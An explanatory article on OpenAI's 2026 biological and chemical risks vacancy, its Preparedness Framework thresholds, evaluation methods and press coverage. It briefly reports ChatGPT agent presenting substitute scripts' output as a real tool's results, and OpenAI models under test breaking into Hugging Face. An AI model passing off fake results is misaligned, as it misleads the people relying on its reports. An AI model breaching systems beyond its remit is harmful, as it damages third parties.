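# OpenAI's March 2026 vacancy for a biological and chemical risks researcher, and its pay

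## OpenAI's Preparedness team and the risk it works on

In March 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI was hiring a researcher on biological and chemical risks for up to $455,000 a year. The Jerusalem Post, citing the BBC, reported that OpenAI's rival Anthropic was advertising for a policy manager for chemical weapons and high-yield explosives at $245,000 to $285,000. Cyber Daily, a security news site, described the OpenAI salary as "almost double" Anthropic's.

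Both jobs were meant to stop AI models from helping users make dangerous weapons, according to Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026). The OpenAI job was on the Preparedness team, a safety research group that measures and mitigates extreme risks from the company's models. The new researcher would mainly build and maintain tests. OpenAI explains the purpose of such tests in its Preparedness Framework, a published set of rules that ties the safeguards a model must have to what it can do.

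### How a model could help with a weapon

A language model that can explain a failed experiment to a student can, in principle, do the same for someone trying to produce a pathogen or a toxic chemical. Semafor calls this worry the "democratization of deadly technologies" and compares it to how AI has already made coding and translation easier for beginners.

The extra help is usually called uplift, meaning how much a model improves a person's ability to do something harmful compared with the other tools that person could use. A model that only repeats what a textbook or search engine would have supplied gives little uplift, even if its answer looks alarming.

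Uplift can go to novices or to experts, and the dangers differ. Fortune (2025) explained "novice uplift" as help for people with limited scientific knowledge. OpenAI's own definition of a novice assumes a little more knowledge: "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". Help for novices increases the number of people who could carry out an attack with an agent that specialists already know how to make. The fear about experts is that a model would let them develop a new threat, for which society has few defenses ready.

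How much a novice could gain from AI is in dispute. Laboratory work depends partly on tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by practice and that manuals convey badly, and some safety assessments have relied on it as a barrier. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the research organization RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that such assessments may create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. His case is evidence that difficult chemistry does not stop every lone attacker, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because he had no chatbot and made an explosive rather than a virus. For viruses, Brent and McKelvey cite past efforts to document the production steps.

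OpenAI turns a general worry into something it can test by writing a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, by what steps, and where a model could help. For biological weapons, it divides the process into five stages, from ideation to release. It then runs capability evaluations, which test what a model can do in a dangerous field, such as whether it can supply sensitive information at each stage. A high score means that the model could supply help the threat model identifies as important, but the likelihood of an attack still has to be inferred. Where the inferred risk looks worrying, OpenAI adds safeguards to stop or detect misuse, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring its use and banning accounts.

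### What the Preparedness team does

OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks*, the advertisement for the March vacancy, lists three tasks for the Preparedness team. First, the team monitors and predicts what frontier models, the most capable ones, can do. Second, it keeps misuse safeguards, security measures and alignment tools (methods for making a model behave as its developers intend) on track to handle extreme threats that may arise later. Third, it maintains the Preparedness Framework, sets mitigation targets and coordinates with other staff to meet them.

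OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*, an advertisement for a related job, contains the same list, but its mitigation task also covers safeguards against misalignment, where the model itself acts harmfully without any malicious user. Biological and chemical work is therefore one part of a wider remit that includes cyberattacks and the possibility of AI systems speeding up their own development.

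The March vacancy was mostly for measurement work. The researcher would be responsible for the scientific validity of the team's evaluations and would produce the reports that OpenAI's leaders rely on at a launch.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team. OpenAI denied this, according to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), and said the research leaders for each risk area report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

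### The Preparedness Framework and its versions

OpenAI (2023) described its work on such a framework that October, in an update for the UK government's AI Safety Summit. On December 18, 2023, it published the first beta version as a "living document" on how it would track, evaluate, forecast and protect against catastrophic risks. The framework limited development and deployment according to a model's risk level.

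Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is dated April 15, 2025. OpenAI dropped the risk levels "low" and "medium", which it said had played no operational part in the work, and kept High and Critical. It also narrowed the framework to "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. Persuasion, the use of models to sway political views, did not fit that definition, so OpenAI moved it to other policies.

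Within this scope OpenAI keeps what it calls Tracked Categories, the capabilities it measures for each major release. To qualify, a risk must meet five criteria:

- Someone can identify a plausible causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Evaluations can measure capabilities that closely track that harm.
- The harm reaches the threshold for severity.
- The outcome is "net new", so that nobody could bring it about in the same way, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
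- The harm is immediate, or no feasible remedy exists once it has begun.

The three categories that passed are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Policy documents usually group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together as CBRN, as does OpenAI's March advertisement. The framework, however, puts nuclear and radiological capabilities on a secondary list for further research. OpenAI says this is because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and because anyone trying to build a weapon also faces physical obstacles such as obtaining fissile material.

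Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework is the latest published version as of December 2026, though OpenAI has said that it will change. On May 28, 2026, the company added a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. When introducing that document, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

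The pressure to revise the framework came from cybersecurity. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, a widely used repository of AI software, and OpenAI found that an upcoming model called Astra might be Critical in its hacking ability. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported on August 18 that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published that day, used milder wording, promising that "we will evolve our Preparedness Framework" but giving no date. Six weeks later, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still "working on a framework" to codify its newer training practices. The version 2 thresholds remain in use. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document published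 with its newest models on November 17, has separate sections for tests of High and Critical biological capability.

### What High and Critical mean

In general terms, OpenAI defines a High capability as one that significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and a Critical capability as one that opens a new route "with no ready precedent". Its definitions for biology and chemistry are more specific.

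A model is High if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". "Counterfactual" refers to uplift, measured against a person with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. If the baseline were updated over time, each new model would look harmless compared with the slightly weaker one people already had, and a long series of small improvements could pass without any of them counting as High. At this level, OpenAI fears more frequent biological or chemical terrorism by non-state groups using known agents.

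A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector". OpenAI's standard for "highly dangerous" is a new agent comparable to those in Class A, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's top category for bioterrorism, which includes smallpox. The second is that, once someone connects the model to tools and equipment, it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat "without human intervention". OpenAI says millions of people could die.

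Chemistry gets less attention than the category's name suggests. The second Critical condition mentions only biological threats, and the example in the first is also biological. OpenAI explains in a footnote that biological threats are potentially more severe, so it prioritizes biological evaluations and uses them as indicators for the whole category. It still promises safeguards against both biological and chemical threats. A model that was unusually good at weapons chemistry but mediocre at biology could therefore score low on the evaluations OpenAI prioritizes.

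The two thresholds also differ in when they take effect. OpenAI must have security controls in place while it develops a High model, and misuse safeguards of a matching standard before "external deployment", when outsiders can use the model. The misuse requirement for this category does not cover use by OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI first treated a launch as High in biology and chemistry in July 2025, according to its *ChatGPT agent System Card*. Its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, have the same rating, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

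For a Critical model, safeguards must be in place during development, even if OpenAI plans no release. Version 2 does not describe those safeguards, but OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified them. It also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

Events overtook that expectation in cybersecurity, though not in biology. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI declared Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra* (2026), using the thresholds of version 2. The rule on halting is the same for both fields, so Astra is the best available guide to what would follow a Critical rating in biology. Fortune (2026) described the policy as a commitment to pause development at that point, but OpenAI's pause was partial. It paused some training for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28,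 and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It then judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. One could argue that this complied with the policy, because OpenAI specified the safeguards Astra needed and went on once it had them. But it specified them in a blog post, for one model in one field, and there is still no published standard for the safeguards a model would need if it reached Critical in biology.

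### Who decides

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations, on each model the framework covers. It decides in advance which scores would suggest the model has reached a threshold, but the test results alone do not determine the model's rating. OpenAI tries to match what a capable attacker would have by testing with the strongest settings, the best available supporting software and a version of the model that almost never refuses. It still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release.

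The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across OpenAI and also approves the threat models. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which may involve outside experts or laboratory studies. It can also weigh other evidence, including doubts about the tests.

If the model has crossed a threshold, the group reviews a Safeguards Report. The report describes how severe harm could occur, the safeguard meant to prevent each route to it, evidence of how well those safeguards work, and the remaining risk. The group may then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones. OpenAI Leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions.

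Everyone in this chain works for OpenAI or sits on its board. Outside testing is optional, and OpenAI uses it when it judges that a release warrants it and a suitable tester is available. But the company promises to publish the scope of its tests and its reasons for a major release, redacted where it thinks necessary.

Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but OpenAI attaches no number to "sufficiently". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique of version 2, concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment", partly because it doesn't specify the level of assurance required. Based on the text alone, this criticism seems right. Two honest advisory groups could read the same Safeguards Report and reach opposite recommendations without breaking a rule. The critique adds that the framework contains very little about the evaluations themselves,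 so readers have to look for them in the system cards.

OpenAI also reserves the right to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It may do so only if it rigorously confirms the release, judges that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announces the change publicly, and keeps its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

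## 2025 to January 2026: models treated as a biological risk, and the first vacancies

OpenAI had advertised for people to work on biological and chemical risks at least twice before March 2026. In February 2025 it wanted an engineer to build tests, and that September a lead researcher to run safeguards. Between the two advertisements, it began treating new models as if they could help a novice make a biological weapon, though it was not sure they could.

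### The February 2025 vacancy

OpenAI's vacancy for a *Research Engineer, Preparedness (Biology/CBRN)* appeared on February 27, 2025. The engineer would join the Preparedness team in San Francisco, look for emerging risks from AI, build and refine evaluations of frontier models, and design systems that could run those evaluations at scale. The engineer would also help write "best practice" guidelines for safety evaluations. OpenAI offered $245,000 to $440,000.

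The vacancy mentions biology only in its title. The description of the work doesn't mention pathogens, chemicals or laboratories, and OpenAI could have used the same text to hire someone to work on the risk of cyberattacks. It wanted experience in machine-learning research engineering, in monitoring machine-learning systems, in building applications on language models, "and / or another technical domain applicable to AI risk". OpenAI did not ask for a biologist, though one could have applied under that last phrase. It also wanted a "red-teaming mindset", the habit of looking at a system as an attacker would.

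OpenAI restricted the job to "U.S. persons", meaning citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum, because the engineer might need access to technical data covered by US export controls. Nothing else in the vacancy text suggests that the work could be sensitive.

OpenAI's later job titles in this field named only biology and chemistry. This was in line with version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, which it published seven weeks after the advertisement.

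### The warning of June 2025

OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 18, 2025) that it expected upcoming models to reach High capability in biology. Its o3 model was still below that threshold. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected "some of the successors" of o3 to reach it, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). He was worried about models helping novices make biological weapons, not about new kinds of weapon.

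OpenAI accepted that the need for access to laboratories and materials was still a barrier, though not an absolute one. It also admitted that its assessments depended on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon and could not definitively predict misuse.

Despite that uncertainty, OpenAI concluded that it was unacceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding how strong the safeguards should be. This seems right, given how hard the question is to settle by experiment. Researchers can't let novices try to make a real weapon, so the nearest substitute is a trial in which novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks with a model's help. OpenAI said it was investing in such studies while it put safeguards in place.

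Anthropic had acted first. Axios reported that it activated new precautions when it released Claude 4 in May 2025, because the model might help spread biological and nuclear threats.

### ChatGPT agent and the first High rating

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for a user, on July 17, 2025. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* noted that this was the first launch OpenAI had treated as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but was taking a "precautionary approach".

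OpenAI's main argument was that small gains could together carry a model over the High threshold. Earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, and ChatGPT agent was somewhat better.

The test results were mixed. On 108 questions about errors in published laboratory procedures, ChatGPT agent scored higher than the earlier models, but every model scored below the median expert's 42%. On virology troubleshooting it did no better than its predecessors, although even the older GPT-4o had beaten the average human score of 40%. On questions about tacit knowledge, every model scored above 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but none exceeded the experts' consensus score of 80%.

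ChatGPT agent's clearest advantage over o3 was in finding and combining information. Eight people from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested a version that OpenAI had trained not to refuse. They judged it about as capable as o3, except on tasks that rewarded searching through many sources. On a small sample of ten hard questions that required such searching, it answered four correctly, against an average of 1.5 for o3. The testers thought this ability would be particularly useful to a malicious actor. The model could also be unreliable. When it failed to install a biological design tool, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's results.

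OpenAI also gave seven biosafety and biosecurity experts three to five hours each with the unrestricted version. They saw substantial potential for uplift, especially for graduate students and for researchers from other fields with laboratory experience. Less experienced users would still need practical skill and judgment, and the model made mistakes that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work and thousands of dollars. The people the model could help most were therefore somewhat more skilled than the novices in OpenAI's definition of High. OpenAI had allowed for this by adding a second scenario to its threat model, in which the model helps experts make and use known biological threats.

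It did run a trial with novices. Most of the evidence came from contractors with a background in science or engineering but not biology, who took two one-hour quizzes on producing abrin, a plant toxin, or anthrax. They could use search engines for both quizzes and ChatGPT agent for one of them. The average abrin score was 44.7% without the model and 50.5% with it. The average anthrax score was 37.8% without the model and 36.9% with it.

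OpenAI concluded that the model had no large effect on the scores. It had designed the trial to detect an effect of 0.6 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average), so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. A bigger limitation is that participants used a pre-release version of the product, and OpenAI classed the trial as a test of its safeguards. A small difference in scores could mean that the model had little useful information to give, or that it had a good deal and the safeguards blocked it.

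So OpenAI had experts' opinions of the unrestricted model and quiz scores from novices who used the product. It had no trial of novices using the unrestricted model, though such a trial would have come closest to its own definition of High. It also listed no laboratory trial among its evaluations of ChatGPT agent.

Given those gaps, the precaution was sensible. Underestimating the danger could cause irreversible harm, while overestimating it would mean extra work and some refusals of legitimate questions, which OpenAI accepted would happen. Fortune (2025) quoted a member of OpenAI's staff who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible to release this model without comprehensive mitigations". The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological security, also approved of the decision. Its *Risky Business* presented the rating as an example for other developers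 because OpenAI had acted without definitive evidence of risk.

The rating became harder to interpret, because an outsider who sees "High" cannot tell whether a model has crossed the threshold or OpenAI merely could not rule it out. OpenAI treated GPT-5, its next flagship, the same way in August 2025. It again lacked definitive evidence and judged that the model was still "on the cusp". This time its main stated reason was "organizational readiness" for future updates that might be more capable, meaning that it wanted the safeguards running before it needed them.

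OpenAI later extended the practice to its Instant models, which are built for quick answers, starting with GPT-5.5 Instant. The evidence of High capability was much stronger by September 2026, when OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card*. Astra scored 48% on a test of troubleshooting unpublished laboratory procedures, compared with 36% for an expert at the 80th percentile. It remained below the provisional marks OpenAI had set for Critical capability in biology.

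### The research lead of September 2025

Once OpenAI treated its models as High, it had to keep safeguards working across its products. Heidecke had told Axios in June that even a failure rate of one in 100,000 would not be good enough: "We basically need, like, near perfection".

On September 23, about ten weeks after the launch of ChatGPT agent, OpenAI advertised for someone to lead this work. *Research Lead, Chemical & Biological Risk* (2025) describes a person who would "design, implement, and oversee an end-to-end mitigation stack". A mitigation stack is a set of layered safeguards, so that one can catch what another misses. "End-to-end" meant covering everything from preventing misuse to enforcing the rules against users who attempted it.

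The lead would fit the safeguards into each OpenAI product, keep them working as use grew, and test them against new threats. Other staff would model the risks, and the lead would match the safeguards to their forecasts. OpenAI also wanted someone to "make decisive calls on technical trade-offs within the bio risk domain". It gave no examples, but the system card for ChatGPT agent shows one such trade-off. OpenAI had tuned its filters to catch as many dangerous conversations as possible, knowing that they would also block some harmless ones.

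OpenAI wrote in this advertisement that the research lead would "ensure our products cannot be misused for severe harm". That goes further than the "sufficiently minimize" standard in its Preparedness Framework, and no set of filters can guarantee it.

The qualifications were mostly those of a senior machine-learning engineer. OpenAI asked for experience with deep learning and transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models. It also asked for familiarity with the methods for training and fine-tuning them, strong software engineering skills, and "significant experience designing and deploying technical safeguards at scale". It listed knowledge of biosecurity or computational biology last, as "Nice to have".

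That order makes some sense, because OpenAI was getting much of its biological expertise from elsewhere. People with master's degrees and doctorates in biology had helped create its evaluation data, and outside specialists had reviewed its threat model. OpenAI had described a related problem with red teaming in its June post. Most people who are good at breaking AI safeguards cannot judge whether a biological answer is dangerous, and most biologists have little practice at breaking safeguards, so the company paired them for its most sophisticated tests. A research lead with no biology would need a similar partnership. The risk is that the person making the "decisive calls" would depend on advisers to know which answers were dangerous.

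The same job also appeared that autumn as OpenAI's *Lead Research Engineer / Scientist, Chemical & Biological Risk*. The job board of Glynn Capital, an investment firm, showed it as closed by February 24, 2026, with a listed salary of $460,000, but another board still showed it as open on March 31. The closure notice is probably the better evidence, since boards that copy advertisements often leave old ones up. If it is correct, OpenAI had stopped taking applications for this job before the March vacancy made the news.

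### A new head of preparedness

OpenAI was also looking for someone to run the whole program. Its previous head of preparedness, Aleksander Madry, had moved in 2024 to a role related to AI reasoning, according to Rogelberg (2025), in *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the search on X on December 27, 2025, and warned that "this will be a stressful job". The post put cybersecurity first but also invited people who wanted to help decide "how we release biological capabilities".

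The new head would combine the two kinds of work that OpenAI had advertised separately earlier in the year. OpenAI's *Head of Preparedness* vacancy offered a salary of $555,000 and made one person responsible for capability evaluations, threat models and mitigations. That person would lead a "small, high-impact team", make sure that test results informed launch decisions, and revise the Preparedness Framework as new risks appeared. Biosecurity experience was again only nice to have, as was experience in other areas such as cybersecurity and deception by AI models.

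On February 3, 2026, Altman announced that Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic, would lead the Preparedness team (Tang, 2026, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at US$555,000 with Anthropic hire*). Altman called him "by far the best candidate" (The Decoder, *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*). Scandinaro wrote of "risks of extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and added that there was "not much time" for the work. A few weeks later, news outlets began comparing OpenAI's and Anthropic's vacancies.

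### The comparison of January 2026

Konrad (2026) had already made that comparison in *Why Are Two Of The Biggest AI Startups Hiring Chemical Weapons Experts?*, published in the newsletter Upstarts Media on January 21, 2026, two months before the wider coverage. The article was about the Anthropic vacancy, which a reader had sent in after an earlier article on the two companies' expansion into health technology. Konrad then looked for similar jobs at other AI startups and found OpenAI's research lead position.

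The headline fit Anthropic's vacancy but not OpenAI's. Anthropic wanted a doctorate in chemistry, chemical engineering or a similar field, and expertise in explosives, chemical weapons or both, while OpenAI might hire someone who had never studied either subject. Konrad noticed that the OpenAI job seemed more senior and paid more. According to the article, such hiring was not entirely new. Large AI companies already employed former government agents and counterterrorism experts, and Google DeepMind had advertised for a biosecurity researcher more than a year before.

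Konrad had compared Anthropic's policy manager job with the job of running OpenAI's safeguards. In March, news outlets compared the same Anthropic job with a different OpenAI vacancy, for a researcher who would mainly build and maintain tests.

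## March 2026: what the vacancy asked for and how it was reported

OpenAI's March vacancy was for an engineer to build tests and vouch for their results. The job title mentioned biology and chemistry, but the description also covered cyberattacks and other extreme risks. Several news outlets reported that OpenAI wanted a weapons expert, although it did not ask for any knowledge of weapons.

### Where the text came from

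OpenAI has removed the original advertisement, and its web address now leads to a general list of jobs. Cyber Daily's *5 years of experience required* (2026), published on March 18, quotes much of the wording. The same passages appear in OpenAI's *Researcher, Preparedness* (2026), an advertisement posted on January 20 for a general job on the same team. Job boards carried full copies of the March vacancy, which list the same duties and qualifications as the general job. OpenAI seems to have written only the title specifically for biology and chemistry.

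Most of the text came from an earlier general advertisement, OpenAI's *Research Engineer, Preparedness*, which has the same four duties and nearly the same qualifications. OpenAI had already reused both for the biology job of February 2025. The general advertisement lacks the two sentences that make the researcher responsible for the "scientific validity" of the team's tests, which contain most of what was specific to the job in 2026.

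It is unclear when OpenAI first used the biology and chemistry title. The vacancy was probably online by March 17, when Semafor, citing the BBC, reported that OpenAI had a job similar to Anthropic's. *Anthropic and OpenAI Hire Weapons Experts to Prevent AI Misuse* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, is dated March 13 but does not name the OpenAI job. On one job board, the vacancy has a lower listing number than a cybersecurity job OpenAI posted on February 19, which hints at an earlier start. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI may have created the listing for the general job and renamed it later.

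OpenAI later rewrote its description of the team but kept the researcher's duties the same. In mid-March, a job board still carried the general advertisement with OpenAI's January wording. There, OpenAI described the team as monitoring models "with an eye towards misuse risks" that could be catastrophic for society. In later copies of the biology and chemistry vacancy, it described the team's focus as "AI threats to global security" and its work as including alignment tools as well as safeguards against misuse.

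### What the researcher would do

OpenAI wrote that the researcher would "own the scientific validity of our frontier preparedness capability evaluations", meaning they would be responsible for whether the tests measure what their designers say they measure. A model that does well on multiple-choice questions about viruses might be able to guide someone through an experiment, or it might only be good at picking the right answer from a list. Low scores can also be misleading, as they may have been in OpenAI's 2025 trial with novices if safeguards blocked the useful answers. The researcher would have to spot such problems and work out what conclusions a result could support.

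New tests had to be "grounded in real threat models", meaning they should cover the steps at which an attacker would need help. If a model failed very hard biochemistry questions that no attacker would need to answer, that would reveal little about the danger.

OpenAI had a separate job for writing threat models. According to OpenAI's *Threat Modeler, Preparedness*, the person in this job covers every area of misuse, including biology, cyberattacks and attack planning, as well as the risk of losing control of an AI system. The threat modeler also works with the technical staff to make sure their evaluations cover the severe risks, and helps the biology and cybersecurity leads estimate how much risk remains once safeguards are in place.

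This division of labor is sensible, but it can leave gaps in the testing. If the threat modeler overlooks a route to a weapon, even an excellent set of tests can miss it. The threat modeler might also identify a step that depends on manual skill, which is hard to test with written questions. The researcher would then have to find a substitute and report honestly how good it was.

OpenAI wanted these tests to cover "high-consequence domains like CBRN as well as cyber and other frontier-risk areas". It also wanted help in understanding "the whole spectrum of AI safety concerns". Someone hired under the biology and chemistry title could therefore have spent part of their time on tests of hacking. Most of the work would probably still have matched the title, since OpenAI was also advertising for a cybersecurity researcher.

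The researcher would also maintain existing tests so that they "don't stale or silently regress". A test goes stale when it stops providing useful information. This can happen when every new model gets nearly full marks, or when the questions are in models' training data, so that a model can remember the answers instead of working them out.

"Regress" comes from software engineering, where a regression is a fault that makes something work less well than it used to. A regression is silent if it produces no error message. For instance, an update to the testing software might cut off a model's longer answers halfway through, which would lower its score. Customers complain when an ordinary product gets worse, but a lower score for dangerous capability makes a model look safer, so staff who hope to release it have little reason to look for a fault.

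The researcher would also "define datasets, graders, rubrics, and threshold guidance". These are the parts of an exam:

- The dataset is the collection of questions or tasks.
- A grader marks the answers, and can be a person, a simple program or another AI model.
- A rubric is the marking scheme, which sets out what a good answer must contain.
- Threshold guidance is advice on which scores would suggest that a model has reached High or Critical capability.

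The advice on thresholds is the hardest of these to justify scientifically. The framework defines High by whether novices could make a known threat with a model's help. No written test measures that directly, so someone has to argue that a certain result is close enough to worry about. If the cutoff score is too low, OpenAI will impose strict safeguards on harmless models, and if it is too high, a dangerous model could pass. "Guidance" is accurate because the Safety Advisory Group can weigh other evidence before deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold.

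Finally, the researcher would write up the results as "auditable artifacts", meaning documents that let someone else retrace the work. OpenAI's three examples were capability reports, which go to the Safety Advisory Group, system cards, which go to the public, and "evaluation cards", which it did not explain. The name suggests short records of what each test measures and how to read its results. OpenAI wanted documents that "leadership can trust during high-stakes launches".

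That phrase gives an idea of the pressure in the job. A launch involves many teams and much money, and a worrying result may arrive days before it. The researcher would need evidence that could withstand objections from colleagues who wanted to go ahead. But OpenAI did not offer the researcher a vote on the release or the power to delay it.

The four older duties, which OpenAI carried over from the February 2025 vacancy, were broader. One was to design systems that could support evaluations at scale. This matters because a test that takes a specialist a week each time is of limited use when new versions arrive frequently.

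### Who could apply

OpenAI's list of people who "might thrive" in the job starts with those who are "passionate and knowledgeable" about short-term and long-term AI safety risks. OpenAI also wanted people who think unconventionally and can see projects through in a very fast-moving workplace. It did not ask for a degree in chemistry, biology or any other subject, or set a minimum number of years of experience. It did not mention work on weapons, in a laboratory or in government.

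As in February 2025, OpenAI required experience in machine-learning engineering or "another technical domain applicable to AI risk", which could include chemistry or biology. It also said it would be great if applicants had experience of red teaming, "be it computer systems or otherwise", understood the effects of AI on society, and could communicate well with people in other departments.

OpenAI wrote its February advertisement for a cybersecurity researcher differently. *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) lists duties specific to the field, although most of the qualifications are those of a machine-learning engineer. The researcher would help build safeguards against hacking, test them against new kinds of attack, and weigh how much misuse they caught against delays, users' privacy and the usefulness of the model. Knowledge of cybersecurity was "nice to have". The biology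 and chemistry vacancy had a matching title, but the job was to build tests instead of safeguards, and OpenAI did not list knowledge of the subject even as a bonus.

OpenAI probably reused a general text without adapting it, so the omission doesn't show that it thought such knowledge was useless. Whoever read the applications may well have preferred a candidate who had worked in a biology laboratory, and parts of the job would be hard to do well without that experience. An engineer can find out whether questions have leaked or a grader is broken, but it takes a biologist or a chemist to write a rubric that distinguishes a procedure that would work from one that only sounds right. The advertisement is good evidence that OpenAI did not publicly ask for a weapons expert, but much weaker evidence about whom it would have hired.

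OpenAI restricted the job to "U.S. persons", as it had in February 2025, because the work might involve technology or technical data controlled by two sets of export rules. The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces, mainly cover products and technology that have both civilian and military uses, including some pathogens and toxins. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which the State Department enforces, cover weapons and related technical data, including chemical and biological agents developed for war.

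These rules can apply even when nothing leaves the country. If a company in San Francisco shows controlled technical data to an employee who is not a US person, the law treats this as an export, and the company may need a government license. Hiring only US persons avoids the need for a license. This excludes people on temporary work visas, but applicants need not be citizens. The job board Jobright wrongly labeled OpenAI's general job, *Researcher, Preparedness*, "U.S. Citizen Only".

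OpenAI wrote only that the job "may require" access to controlled material and did not say what kind, so the restriction does not establish that the researcher would handle weapons secrets. OpenAI also did not apply the restriction to every sensitive job. Its advertisement for the threat modeler, who would have to describe in detail how someone could carry out a biological attack, has no such clause.

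### How Anthropic's job differed

Anthropic's *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives* advertises for a specialist. Its ten duties include designing evaluations, which overlaps with OpenAI's March vacancy, but most of the others have no counterpart there.

| | OpenAI's researcher | Anthropic's policy manager |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Biology and chemistry in the title; CBRN, cyberattacks and other extreme risks in the text | Chemical weapons and explosives, with some knowledge of radiological weapons |
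| Evaluations | The main duty | One of ten duties |
| Threat models | Bases tests on them | Writes them |
| Users' conversations | No duty listed | Reviews them for violations of policy |
| Urgent cases | No duty listed | Responds rapidly |
| Education | No degree specified | At least a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience; ideally a doctorate in chemistry or a related field |
| Experience | Machine-learning engineering or another relevant technical field | Ideally five to eight years or more in chemical weapons or explosives defense |
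| Foreign applicants | US persons only | Visa sponsorship possible |

The review of users' conversations best explains why Anthropic wanted a chemist. In its advertisement, "traffic" means what people type into its models and what the models answer. Many questions about toxic or explosive substances come from students, farmers and industrial chemists. Someone has to decide which questions are dangerous, and do so quickly when colleagues escalate an alarming case. OpenAI's researcher, by contrast, could spend weeks on a test and consult a specialist about each question.

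Anthropic's threat models would cover the chemicals someone could use to make a weapon, the routes for synthesizing it and the techniques for making it usable. The manager would then turn this knowledge into safety requirements for the AI models and work with software engineers on systems that automatically detect dangerous requests. At OpenAI, the threat modeler and other staff did much of the equivalent work.

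Anthropic listed the doctorate and the years of experience under "You may be a good fit if you", and encouraged people to apply even if they did not meet every qualification. The only education it strictly required was a bachelor's degree in a related field or equivalent experience. Cyber Daily's headline, "5 years of experience required", therefore overstated Anthropic's requirement, and OpenAI had not specified any number of years.

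Anthropic was also hiring specialists in other fields. In July 2026, Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) counted 32 openings there for work on preventing misuse, including one for an analyst of radiological and nuclear harms.

Other OpenAI jobs were closer to Anthropic's than the March vacancy was. On March 13, OpenAI posted *Abuse Investigator (CBRN)* (2026), a position in its Intelligence and Investigations department. The title suggests work on actual misuse by users, as in Anthropic's traffic reviews. The same department later looked for "an expert in biological and chemical risks" to lead red teaming for biosafety and help run its "bio bounty" programs, in which outside researchers test OpenAI's biological safeguards. So OpenAI was willing to ask explicitly for subject expertise when a job depended on it.

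### How news outlets described the two jobs

In its headline, Cyber Daily said OpenAI and Anthropic were "looking to hire chemical weapons experts". This fairly described Anthropic's job but not OpenAI's, which had "risks" in its title and did not mention weapons expertise in its requirements. The article was more accurate than its headline, because it gave OpenAI's job title correctly and quoted the sentence about hiring "exceptional research engineers". But Cyber Daily also wrote that the researcher would build systems to "evaluate and mitigate" the risks, whereas OpenAI had mentioned only systems to support evaluations.

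Other outlets described the job as one for explosives experts. Semafor wrote that "Major AI firms are hiring explosives experts" and that OpenAI had "a similar job". Digital Watch made the same claim about both companies in its headline, *AI safety push sees Anthropic and OpenAI recruit explosives specialists*. OpenAI's advertisement does not mention explosives. The word comes from the title of Anthropic's job, and writers covering both vacancies in one headline probably used it for both because it was more striking.

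The error about OpenAI's vacancy was greatest in the OECD entry. Its summary, which is labelled as AI-generated, describes both companies as recruiting experts in "chemical, radiological, and biological weapons". The database classifies the matter as an "AI hazard" because people could use AI to create such weapons.

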